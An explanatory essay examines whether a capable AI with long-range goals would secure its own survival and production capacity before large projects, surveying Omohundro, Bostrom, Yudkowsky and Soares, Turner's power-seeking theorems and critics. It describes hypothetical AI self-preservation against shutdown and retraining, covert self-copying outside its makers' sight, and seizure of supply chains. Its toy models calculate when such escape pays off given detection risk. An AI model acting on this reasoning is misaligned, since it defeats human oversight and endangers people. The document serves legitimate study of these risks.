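# Would an AI Secure Its Own Survival and Manufacturing Before Pursuing Large Projects?

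## The claim and its terms

According to one argument about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a capable AI system with long-range goals would make sure it could keep running and produce its own replacement parts before turning to large projects. In the process, it could do people great harm without hating them, because it would need much of what they depend on and would have no reason of its own to spare them. The main ideas come from papers that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote between 2007 and 2012.

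Suppose a company gives an AI system the job of building a radio telescope on the far side of the Moon and running it for forty years. The system runs on rented chips in a data centre owned by one firm and powered by another, and technicians replace whatever fails. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that people run the power plants behind the grid, that countless parts can break, and that someone has to manufacture the replacements. During those forty years, the company could go bankrupt, its managers could lose interest in the telescope and retrain the system for other work, or a war could stop the supply of chips. Any of these would prevent the telescope from being built, so a system that planned competently for the telescope would have a reason to guard against them.

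Controlling the chips, the power plants and the factories behind them would be one way to guard against them. The claim is that a capable enough system would take that way, and it has four links:

- The system would want to keep running.
- It would build production capacity of its own before it started on its large project.
- It would be able to do so.
- It would give human welfare no weight on the way.

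"Want" is shorthand here and does not imply that an AI has feelings. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He adds that he does not care what the goal is or what kind of software pursues it.

Each link can hold while another fails. An AI system might resist shutdown but be willing to rely on human industry indefinitely. It might have strong reasons to build its own factories but no means of doing so. Or it might build them and still care a good deal about people. For example, a system whose goal is to keep a city supplied with medicine also has a use for reliable chips. A catastrophe can also happen when one link fails. AI Impacts considers a case in which everybody on Earth suddenly dies and the AI system, which can't supply itself,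 probably dooms itself too because nobody is left to keep the machines running.

Different evidence bears on each link as well. Researchers can get some evidence about whether AI systems would act to survive by putting a current model in a situation where shutdown threatens its task. To predict how soon robots could run a chip factory, they need engineering and economic estimates instead. Whether production capacity would come first depends on a trade-off between the losses from delay and the danger of going without that capacity, which simple models can describe. The weight a system gives to human welfare depends on the goals it ends up with, which can't be determined from estimates of factory growth.

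Since the full claim needs all four links, it cannot be more probable than the weakest of them. Someone who gave each link a 70 per cent chance, supposing the others before it held, would have to give the whole about 24 per cent. (The 70 is only for illustration.)

### Goals, misalignment and indifference

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. In the example, the company intends the telescope to be the final goal, and chips, electricity and continued operation are instrumental. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. A system that wanted to prove theorems or corner the market in tin, for example, would also need chips and electricity.

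This matters because it allows a prediction about an agent whose final goal nobody knows. The LessWrong article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge alien structure full of pipes and superconducting cables. An observer who could not tell whether it was meant to manufacture cars or computers could still guess that somebody had built it for a purpose, because nearly any large manufacturing effort benefits from moving materials efficiently through pipes that keep their shape. The argument about AI reasons in the other direction, starting only from the fact that a system has some ambitious goal and inferring the means it would probably want.

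A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The difference need not be large or sinister. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book in 2025 arguing that superintelligent AI would end in human extinction. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does*, a page from the book's online companion, they write that they expect AI systems to have preferences "at least slightly different from what any human intended or asked for". They also make the much stronger claim that small differences would be enough for disaster.

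Superintelligence means an AI much more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Yudkowsky and Soares at one point use a stricter standard, "smarter than humanity collectively", which Lawfare quotes in its discussion of the book. Not every step in the argument requires superintelligence. An AI needs little intelligence to see that a machine without power does no work, but it would need far more to build a chip industry without human help.

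Indifference means giving no weight to human welfare. Unlike a malicious system, which would go out of its way to hurt people, an indifferent one would hurt them only if they stood in its way or had something it could use, and would leave them alone when hurting them would use more resources than it gained. *But why would the AI kill us* quotes Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject, that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. The argument therefore requires only an AI that never gave weight to human welfare in its plans, not one that turns against humanity. Whether training would produce such a system is a separate question from whether it would want to survive.

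### Survival without a survival instinct

The argument is that an AI would have a reason to stay on even without the fear of death that evolution gave animals and that people tend to read into machines. An article in Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only order is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch. In the article, the robot also exterminates anyone who might interfere, but that follows only if it has no easier way to succeed and nothing else to lose. Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), makes the same argument about a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play once someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this, but that members of his lecture audiences have stood up red in the face to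 dispute it.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once summed up a chatbot's behaviour in a test with the words "They want to survive like we do", which sounds like a survival instinct. Asked whether the chatbot had such an instinct in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), he gave the instrumental argument instead: an agent that can form subgoals will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

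*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the most careful version of the claim. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios its future actions can make the goal more likely to be achieved, which gives it a reason to try to survive. Bostrom concludes that under a fairly wide range of conditions, even agents that place no final value on their own survival would "care instrumentally to some degree" about it. This is much weaker than the claim that any AI would fight to stay alive. An AI has less reason to continue if it has nothing left to do or expects a successor to do the job equally well. Some goals even give an AI a reason not to continue. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible and another that aims to be as stupid as possible.

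Still, the reasoning may apply even to an agent with a modest goal. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, becoming slightly more certain each time, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued more.

Survival here would mean that something with the same final goal keeps working towards it. Software can move to another machine or run as several exact copies, so losing one computer or one running copy may matter little to the goal. In the telescope case, retraining the system to sell insurance would do as much damage to the goal as shutting the system down, even though the machine would keep running.

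### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five categories

Omohundro first listed the drives of self-improving systems in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). The four drives are efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Creativity here means developing new concepts, algorithms and devices.

The better-known list is in Omohundro (2008), *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the March 2008 talk. Omohundro argues that goal-seeking systems will model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems will then want to make their goals explicit as a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is) and will try to act as rational economic agents. Almost all of them will protect their utility function from modification and their measures of success from corruption. The list ends with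 self-protection and the acquisition and efficient use of resources.

The step from self-improvement to economic rationality rests on decision theory. In his talk, Omohundro illustrates it with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will drive in circles, burning fuel and time, and never be better off by her own standards. Rivals can exploit such a loop for money. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for these loops and remove them where that did not take too many resources. According to a standard theorem, an agent with no such weaknesses behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Bostrom accepts less of this argument, pointing out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them, and that it saves the effort of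 removing them.

Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Designers can in principle counteract them, and his purpose was to persuade them to. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge like hunger. He remarks that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out tax returns, though filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies.

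Self-improvement is the most disputed item on the list. The legal scholar Peter Salib rejects it in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) and warns that a fixation on insignificant paths to danger could lead people to overlook the significant ones. Omohundro himself had noted that a system would want to deliberate carefully before modifying itself, because a subtle change to its goals would, judged by its present goals, ruin its whole future. The argument about survival and production does not depend on this item, since an AI could want spare parts without wanting to be more intelligent.

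Bostrom's paper turns the idea into a thesis. It holds that there are several instrumental values whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, and that this is true "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. He sorts them into five categories:

- self-preservation;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals as they are;
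- cognitive enhancement, or better reasoning and more knowledge;
- technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into what the agent values;
- resource acquisition.

He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. The thesis matters for the link about human welfare because Bostrom thinks intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, so a very capable system could be indifferent to people.

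Neither author's list specifies an order of steps. Bostrom says his thesis predicts the values an agent would pursue, not the specific actions it would take. He adds that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn them into useful infrastructure, may often do better not to seek more, and that the same may hold for an agent competing with others of similar power. The first AI systems able to plan over decades might well be in that position.

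Omohundro comes closer to saying what a system would do first. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argues that systems will prefer to acquire resources sooner, because they can then use them for longer and keep rivals from taking them first. Efficiency improvements also favor an early start, since they take resources once and bring benefits for the rest of a system's life. But the same essay sets out what he calls the resource balance principle, which says that a system should divide its resources so that the last unit given to each of its parts adds the same amount to its expected success. If that rule extends from a system's parts to its projects, the system might have reason to put some steel into the lunar telescope in the first year, as well as into the chip factory.

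The idea that an AI would secure its survival and manufacturing first comes from later writing, mainly by Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page of their book's companion, they expect an AI to keep using human computers and industrial machines until it has built enough of its own infrastructure with them to be self-sufficient. Ajeya Cotra, who coined the term "self-sufficient AI", uses it in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans* to mean AI systems whose factories, mines and robots could keep them running and growing if every human died.

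## Why survival and production capacity would come before large projects

In *Instrumental convergence*, a page of their book's online companion (not the LessWrong article of the same title), Yudkowsky and Soares describe the order in which they expect an AI to act. They imagine a new superintelligence with many strange goals, none of which it could best fulfil by leaving people happy, alive and free, and try to see its problems from its perspective. They offer their list of strategies as a lower limit, because they are not superintelligent themselves and a real superintelligence would have strategies at least as useful.

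On this account, the AI would start by hiding anything that might alarm people until it had a copy running out of its makers' sight. As long as it ran only on machines they controlled, they could shut it down or rewrite it at any moment. Once it had that copy, losing the original would no longer end its work. It would then add more copies in more unlikely places, some of them reduced to run on modest hardware, until people could not get rid of it even by destroying every chip they knew could run an AI.

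Copies still need electricity and, eventually, new chips. The AI would therefore develop its own infrastructure, perhaps at first by hiring people for small, innocent-looking jobs, until it controlled whole supply chains and their factories. It would defend this infrastructure so well that people who found parts of it could not shut them down, and it would then take away people's means of attacking it. The AI would turn to growth only "after taking care of the bottom few layers on its own hierarchy of needs". Growth here means better versions of the AI, new technologies and eventually large amounts of resources for whatever it originally wanted.

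Most of the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for this order concern reliability. An AI that wants some outcome prefers the plans most likely to bring it about. Other things being equal, it would prefer fast plans, since a week leaves less time for something to go wrong than a century. It would also prefer plans that depend little on other agents' decisions, which is a reason to own a factory even if a human supplier has always delivered. Independence would protect it from accidents as well as opponents, because a pandemic or a nuclear explosion could cut off its power even if nobody was targeting it.

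The AI might not have time to complete these stages in order, because people might build a rival superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that some of the AI's preferences would be open-ended, so it could always use more resources and would rather not share the universe with a rival. They allow that the deadline this creates might even force a young AI to act too early. They also expect some overlap between the stages, with the AI looking for quiet ways to improve its own software while it still runs on a fixed amount of hardware.

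An AI could have reason to take these steps without having reason to take them before large projects. Each step would take time and some would be dangerous, but the page does not estimate the time or the danger. Two small models, with all their numbers invented for illustration, can show when taking these steps first would be worthwhile.

### A model of survival

Suppose a project takes T years and the AI faces a constant hazard rate h, the chance per year that someone or something shuts it down, alters it or destroys it. If any such event ends the project, the AI's chance of finishing is exp(−hT). Now suppose the AI first spends s years working only on its own security, and this lowers its hazard rate to k afterwards. It has to get through s years at the old rate and T years at the new one, so its chance of finishing is exp(−hs − kT).

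The table uses a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, which five years of preparation reduce to 1 per cent.

| Length of project | Yearly hazard rate during preparation | Chance of success if the AI starts at once | Chance if it secures itself first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 90.5% | 60.0% |
| 20 years | 10% | 13.5% | 49.7% |
| 20 years | 40% | 13.5% | 11.1% |
| 40 years | 40% | 1.8% | 9.1% |

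For the twenty-year project, preparation more than triples the chance of success. For the one-year project it lowers that chance, because the AI goes through five dangerous years to make one year safer. Comparing the exponents shows that preparing first raises the chance of success when hs + kT < hT. This means the project's length T must be greater than hs/(h − k), which is about 5.6 years with these numbers.

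The first two rows assume that preparing is no more dangerous than working, which is doubtful. An AI that copied itself onto computers it had no permission to use, or acquired factories through intermediaries, would likely be shut down if anyone noticed. Preparing first lowers the twenty-year project's chance of success if the hazard rate during the five years of preparation exceeds 36 per cent, though at 40 per cent the difference is slight. A forty-year project, such as the lunar telescope, would still benefit from preparation at 40 per cent, but its chance of success would be low either way.

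Much therefore depends on whether the AI can avoid raising alarm, the first step in Yudkowsky and Soares's sequence. An AI that could prepare unseen would keep its hazard rate near the ordinary level, but one that people watched closely would do better not to work on its security unless its project was very long. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI that can outthink the people watching it, so a low hazard rate may be a fair assumption in that case. The first AI systems with long-range goals might be much easier to catch.

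The same arithmetic shows how long to keep preparing. Another year is worthwhile if it reduces the later hazard rate by enough that the reduction, multiplied by the project's length in years, exceeds the hazard rate during that year. If the rate during preparation is 10 per cent, an AI with a forty-year project should spend another year on security even if that lowers the later rate by just over a quarter of a percentage point. For a one-year project, the extra year would have to eliminate the danger just to break even.

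An AI also has safer ways to survive than escaping. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) treats people's standing power to override an AI as a discount on the value of any goal that requires the AI to keep running. Clark adds that this argument does not determine how the AI would respond. It might remove the people who hold this power, comply with them, influence them or make itself indispensable, depending on which option had the smallest downside. A company has little reason to retire a system that behaves well and earns money, so good behaviour may be the easiest way for an AI to stay in operation. If the work the company wants is the project itself, good behaviour would not delay the project either. An AI could therefore put its survival first without leaving its makers' data centre.

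### A model of production

The second model leaves out danger and covers only how the AI could finish a project soonest. Suppose the AI's production capacity (its factories, robots and power plants) doubles every year as long as all its output goes into building more. The project would take 1,000 years at present capacity. If the AI builds capacity for s years before starting the project, capacity grows by a factor of 2^s, and the project then takes 1,000/2^s years. The total time is s + 1,000/2^s years.

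The best time to switch from building capacity to working on the project depends on W, the number of years the project would take at the AI's current capacity. Capacity that doubles in a year grows at a continuous rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 a year, so each extra day of building delays the project by a day but shortens the work by about 0.69 × W days. If W is ten years, the work shrinks by nearly seven days. The AI finishes soonest if it switches when 0.69 × W falls to 1, which happens when W is about 1.44 years.

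So the AI should build capacity until it could finish the project in 1.44 years, and then put everything into the project. If the project would take 1,000 years at the AI's starting capacity, the AI has to multiply that capacity by 693, which takes about 9.4 years of doubling. It finishes after 10.9 years instead of 1,000.

The final phase lasts 1.44 years for any project large enough to justify building capacity first. Making such a project a thousand times larger would add only about ten years, all spent building capacity. A project of one year's output is too small to justify that, so the AI should start it at once. If it spent a year doubling its capacity first, it would finish after eighteen months instead of twelve.

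In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out the same mathematics for large calculations. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a calculation that would take more than 26 months on current machines finishes sooner if its owner waits and buys a better machine. For a calculation of 41.2 months, waiting a year before buying the machine and starting means finishing 3.25 months sooner than starting immediately.

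Unlike the AI in the model, the owner of this calculation builds nothing and simply waits while other people improve the computers. By the same reasoning, an AI with a huge project should want far more capacity before it starts, but it doesn't matter who builds or owns that capacity. If human industry grew as fast as the AI's own factories could, the AI could wait for it and do nothing suspicious in the meantime. The AI needs a further reason to prefer its own factories. It might expect them to grow faster, or it might fear that people would cut off its supplies, which would make the hazard rate relevant again.

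The calculation also compares only plans that switch completely from building to the project. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, the AI might do better to divide its steel between the chip factory and the telescope from the start. Calogero (2020), in *Notes on Optimal Control Theory*, considers this possibility using a factory whose owner wants to sell as much as possible by a fixed date. The owner can reinvest any fraction of the output at any time and sell the rest. Calogero proves that the best plan is to reinvest everything up to a certain moment and sell everything after it, or to sell everything from the start if the date is close. Reinvesting a unit of output is better than selling it as long as the new capacity will produce more than one unit by that date. Calogero maximises output in a fixed time, while the AI minimises the time needed for a fixed output, but the same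 plan solves both problems.

The proof assumes that each new factory is as productive as the last. Biologists have used the same kind of model for annual insect colonies. The classic version predicts that a colony will produce only workers at first and then only males and new queens, but Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007) report that several species produce workers and reproductives at the same time. Natural selection can favour this mixture when a colony's productivity does not grow in proportion to its size, according to *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies*. An AI that used up the best ore and sites first would be in a similar position, and might have reason to start on the telescope while it was still building factories.

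When the two models are combined, the plan that takes 10.9 years has a 34 per cent chance of success at a constant hazard rate of 10 per cent. If the AI first spent five years on preparation that again lowered the rate to 1 per cent, the chance would rise to 54 per cent. With these numbers the AI does best to secure itself, then build, and then turn to the project, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But if preparing raised the hazard rate to 40 per cent during those five years, the chance would fall to 12 per cent. The 1 per cent rate may also be too low for the building years, because people would probably notice a stock of factories growing nearly 700-fold, unless the AI could already defend what it had.

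### When the order would hold

Both models assume that the AI has a long-term goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that survival is useful to a coffee-fetching robot only until it has fetched the coffee, and that broader goals make survival useful for much longer. An AI that wanted only to answer its current question would have no reason to spend five years on its own safety.

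An AI may also have several final goals, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) warns that self-preservation can help with one of them without helping with the whole set. Suppose an AI wants to build the telescope and also wants its makers to stay in charge. Escaping from them would serve the first goal but defeat the second, so whether it tried would depend on how much weight it gave each.

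The AI must also be in real danger of shutdown and have a worthwhile way to reduce that danger. If its hazard rate was only 2 per cent per year, and it could lower the rate to 1 per cent by accepting 40 per cent for five years, the attempt would be worthwhile only for projects longer than 200 years. Clark distinguishes an AI with an incentive, which has a worthwhile way to weaken people's power over it, from an AI with a regret, which has no such way. An AI with the incentive may still not act on it, since other considerations may outweigh it.

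Production capacity comes first only if the project is large compared with what the AI can already use. The telescope might take many years of one contractor's output but only a tiny part of what the world's industry produces in a year, in which case the company can buy it. No existing industry, however, would be enough to satisfy the open-ended preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. How large the project must be also depends heavily on how fast robots could build more robots. If capacity took ten years to double instead of one, building capacity first would save time only on projects that needed more than 14.4 years of present output.

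Finally, in both models the project ends if the AI does. Suppose instead that people would finish a twenty-year project nine times out of ten if the AI could not. The project would then succeed 91 per cent of the time if the AI started at once and 95 per cent if it secured itself first, so the advantage of securing itself first would shrink from 36 percentage points to less than 4. The loss of goodwill from the attempt could easily outweigh that advantage. If the attempt made people so suspicious that they would finish the project only half the time, the chance of success would be 75 per cent, well below the 91 per cent from starting at once.

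An AI might also trust people to decide whether the project should continue. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants engineers to build machines of this kind. In lecture slides from 2020, he describes a robot that aims to satisfy human preferences, is uncertain what they are, and treats people's behaviour as evidence about them. If somebody reaches for the off switch, the robot learns that it may be doing something wrong, and under the right conditions its best response is to let itself be switched off. The argument about override applies to an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees nothing to learn from being stopped, and Clark accepts that it does not apply to an agent like Russell's robot.

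### The objection that machines have no instincts

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that the worry about AI seeking survival or power confuses machines with animals. They wrote that intelligence evolved in animals because it helped them survive and spread, and that natural selection built those aims into their nervous systems as instincts. They argued that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set. They added that intelligence need not bring a desire for power even among animals. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

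Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, believes that competition between AI developers is already exposing AI systems to natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* that AI development is more like the domestication of animals, because designers choose which systems to develop further and prefer friendly and obedient ones. If that selection works, it would affect the AI's final goals and its willingness to trust people, but a long project would still need electricity and spare parts.

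Russell answered LeCun and Zador with an argument that doesn't rely on instincts. In the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he presents his version of the coffee example as a toy Markov decision process (a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions step by step to earn rewards). The robot earns a reward only for fetching the coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the risk of being switched off, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Russell calls this "a simple mathematical observation", and researchers have since proved more general theorems about shutdown.

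His example shows that self-preservation does not require an instinct. Of the conditions above, it concerns exposure to shutdown, and any exposure is enough because pressing the button has no downside for the robot. It does not address production capacity, since fetching coffee does not require a chip factory. The result changes if pressing the button is dangerous. If the person would switch off the robot one time in ten, but pressing the button would get the robot destroyed two times in ten, the robot should not press it.

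Zador made a similar objection in the debate. He argued that a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect them. A robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have endless harmless ways to stay on, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent. Zador's point is a good argument against the idea that an AI would usually do best to kill people, but the robot would still have a reason to stay on. In the survival model, his objection amounts to a high hazard rate during preparation.

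LeCun pointed out that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself and people can turn it off. That is true of a short task like fetching coffee, but the forty-year telescope is a long-range goal. He also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. In the survival model, an instrumental goal matters exactly as much as it contributes to the final goal, so its strength depends on the job. Security raises the chance of completing the twenty-year project by 36 percentage points and lowers the chance of completing the one-year project by 30. Survival can be similarly conditional in animals. Human Progress mentions the honeybee, which dies when it stings because its survival instinct gives way when that serves its genes.

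LeCun also argued that an AI's machines would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second AI designed only to neutralise a dangerous one would win every time if both had similar computing resources. Both threats would make the dangerous AI more likely to be stopped while it prepared, perhaps so likely that the attempt would not be worthwhile. But he gave no evidence that the specialised AI would always win, and an AI that had already made hidden copies or gained its own factories might have more computing resources than its opponent.

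LeCun relied most on safeguards. He thought that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without them, and "rather incompetent" to leave themselves no way of adding new terms to the objective when problems appeared. A machine that accepted such changes would trust people in a way that securing its own survival and production capacity first rules out. But an AI with a settled goal has the same reason to avoid changes to its objective as to avoid shutdown, so its makers would have to make it willing to accept changes before it could resist them.

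LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from the same case. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and gave this as an example of people correcting an objective when problems surface. Russell took it as evidence that people do put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The case gives both of them some support, but Facebook's software was not making plans to keep its old objective.

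## Theorems on power-seeking and the philosophers' objections

Russell's coffee robot has one known goal, but instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with very different goals, including unknown ones. Proving it therefore requires reasoning about many goals at once. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) developed the first formal theory of this kind.

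They illustrate it with a tiny environment in which an agent stands at a junction with three exits. One leads to a room on the left, one to a room on the right, and the third to a shutdown state. The agent can never leave the shutdown state, and it cannot return to the junction from either room. In the left room, it can stay in one spot for good or move back and forth between two spots. The right room gives it a little more freedom, because it can stay in either of two spots or move between them. The environment has no built-in goal, so they ask which exit would be best for most of the goals the agent might have.

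### Why shutdown is rarely the best exit

A simplified version has six end states: shutdown, two in the left room and three in the right. Suppose each end state has a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution, and the agent is so patient that it cares only about the reward where it settles, so it goes to the end state with the highest reward. Each end state is equally likely to be that one, so shutdown is best one time in six, the left room two times in six and the right room three times in six. If shutdown were one of a hundred end states, it would be best only one time in a hundred.

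The result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that cared only about its next state would compare three random rewards, one for shutdown and one for each of the two room entrances, and would choose shutdown one time in three.

In the original environment, an agent that moves back and forth earns the average of two rewards, which changes how often each option is best. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for a perfectly patient agent about 24 per cent of the time, the left room 29 per cent and the right room 47 per cent.

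The theorem covers every way of assigning any given list of rewards to the states, so it doesn't need random draws. With six different rewards and six end states there are 720 assignments, and the highest reward falls on shutdown in 120 of them. The general proof pairs assignments. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a spot in one of the rooms produces an assignment in which that spot is best. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best under at least as many assignments as choosing it. If there is a third place to settle and the rewards differ, avoiding shutdown is best under more assignments than choosing it.

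Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over possible goals. The discount rate γ is closer to 1 the more the agent cares about the distant future. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. A spot in the right room from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards.

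### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to agents with optimal policies, meaning agents that always follow the best possible plan. It also assumes a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks they can't observe everything relevant.

The environment must also have a certain symmetry, meaning that relabelling the states turns the options that follow one action into part of the larger set that follows another. Few environments meet the strict form of this condition, which covers agents of any patience. Many more meet a looser form, which covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. In Pac-Man, for example, running into the nearest ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes.

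The theorem holds for any initial distribution over reward functions, but "most" means most reassignments of rewards, with each counted equally. The authors concede that some assignments are more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence (2022)*, Turner's thesis, extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Clark describes a related result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, which covers any decision rule that designers could redirect from one goal to another. "Most" and "tends to" still describe the space of possible goals, so neither result gives the probability that a particular AI will seek power.

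Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that patient optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower others.

They do prove that the most powerful position is not always worth reaching. In one example, a longer route leads to three possible end states and a more direct route to only two of them. The longer route gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the direct route is better for two goals in three, because the agent needs the longer one only if it wants the third end state. A chip factory could be a similar detour. It would make many projects possible, but an AI that wants a telescope a contractor can already build may have no use for the other projects.

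### When taking resources is optimal

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already modelled resource acquisition directly. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and its actions there can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent values the final state of each region and adds these values together. It is indifferent to a region if it values every final state of that region equally.

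The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that may need some resources at the start but preserves them and yields something extra. Building solar panels is their example, since the panels eventually return the energy spent on making them. They prove three results about a region where a cheap lunch is available:

- If the agent is indifferent to the region and the cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, at least one optimal plan takes resources there. The agent may do so but doesn't have to.
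- If the agent is indifferent and the extra resources would allow a better outcome elsewhere than it could reach without them, every optimal plan takes resources there.
- If the agent does care about the region, the second result still holds as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

A toy universe made of bits shows how this works. An agent can burn any bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose one region reads 000 and another reads 010, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the first but doesn't care about the second. If it uses only the first region, it can burn one 0 to flip another, which leaves it with a single 1. If it burns all three bits of the second region, it can turn the first into 111.

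An agent that cared about the second region would not necessarily protect it. If the agent wanted 1s there too, it would set some bits to 1 and burn others, and anyone who liked the pattern 010 would still lose it.

The agent has no reason to take resources when taking them would use up more than it gains, when it has no use for more, or when it cares enough about keeping the region as it is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the first condition would protect people from a very powerful AI. An average square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds perhaps a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living matter. More plentiful energy in space would not necessarily keep an AI from taking Earth's, because it could take both. They accept that trade might be the best way to get resources from people, but only while the AI is not much more powerful than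 humanity as a whole.

Their model puts a value only on the final state, so the agent loses nothing by taking its time. It represents the agent's death only crudely, as an event after which its actions have no effect. The model therefore gives an AI a reason to take resources at some point, but it cannot show that the AI should take them before starting its project. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a simple inequality to show that, in general, adding options cannot lower the best result an agent could achieve, provided that adding them has no drawbacks and everything else stays the same. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and can provoke a response, and these were the two drawbacks that mattered most in the survival and production models.

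### Random desires and survival

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. He finds that rationality alone would bias it towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

Simple arithmetic shows where two of these biases could come from. Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and values each outcome at random between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random values, which is seldom very high, so it is the best of the three options only 29 per cent of the time, rather than a third. An option that lets the agent choose between two outcomes later is better than a single fixed outcome two times in three, for the same reason that more choices help in Turner and colleagues' rooms.

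Survival gets the same advantage only if it brings further choices. If the agent is choosing between one certain outcome in which it survives and another in which it doesn't, random desires favour each half the time. Clark points out that Gallow's analysis yields no bias towards self-preservation, and that Gallow would give no better than even odds that such an agent makes choices that promote its survival.

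Clark answers that the argument about override doesn't depend on random goals, since an early shutdown threatens any goal that requires years of operation. Clark concedes that this shows only the direction of the incentive, and that nobody can predict what the agent will do without knowing the incentive's size.

Both are right, but about different agents. Gallow's result counts against the claim that nearly any goal would make an AI want to survive. But a company that orders a lunar telescope wants an AI that will work on it for decades, not one with randomly chosen goals. If training succeeds even partly, the AI's goals will probably favour long periods of operation. Gallow's doubts apply more strongly to an AI that came out of training with goals nobody intended, which is the kind that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

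The bias towards keeping one's desires is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an AI could accept retraining without being irrational. But an AI that is planning for the telescope now can foresee that nobody may build it after the retraining, and it may act on that while it still has the goal.

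### How much power-seeking predicts

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that the earlier theorems left a gap, because they assumed particular kinds of goals, such as a running total of rewards, or particular environments, such as separate regions. He still thinks the power-seeking claim has some truth and tries to state it more generally.

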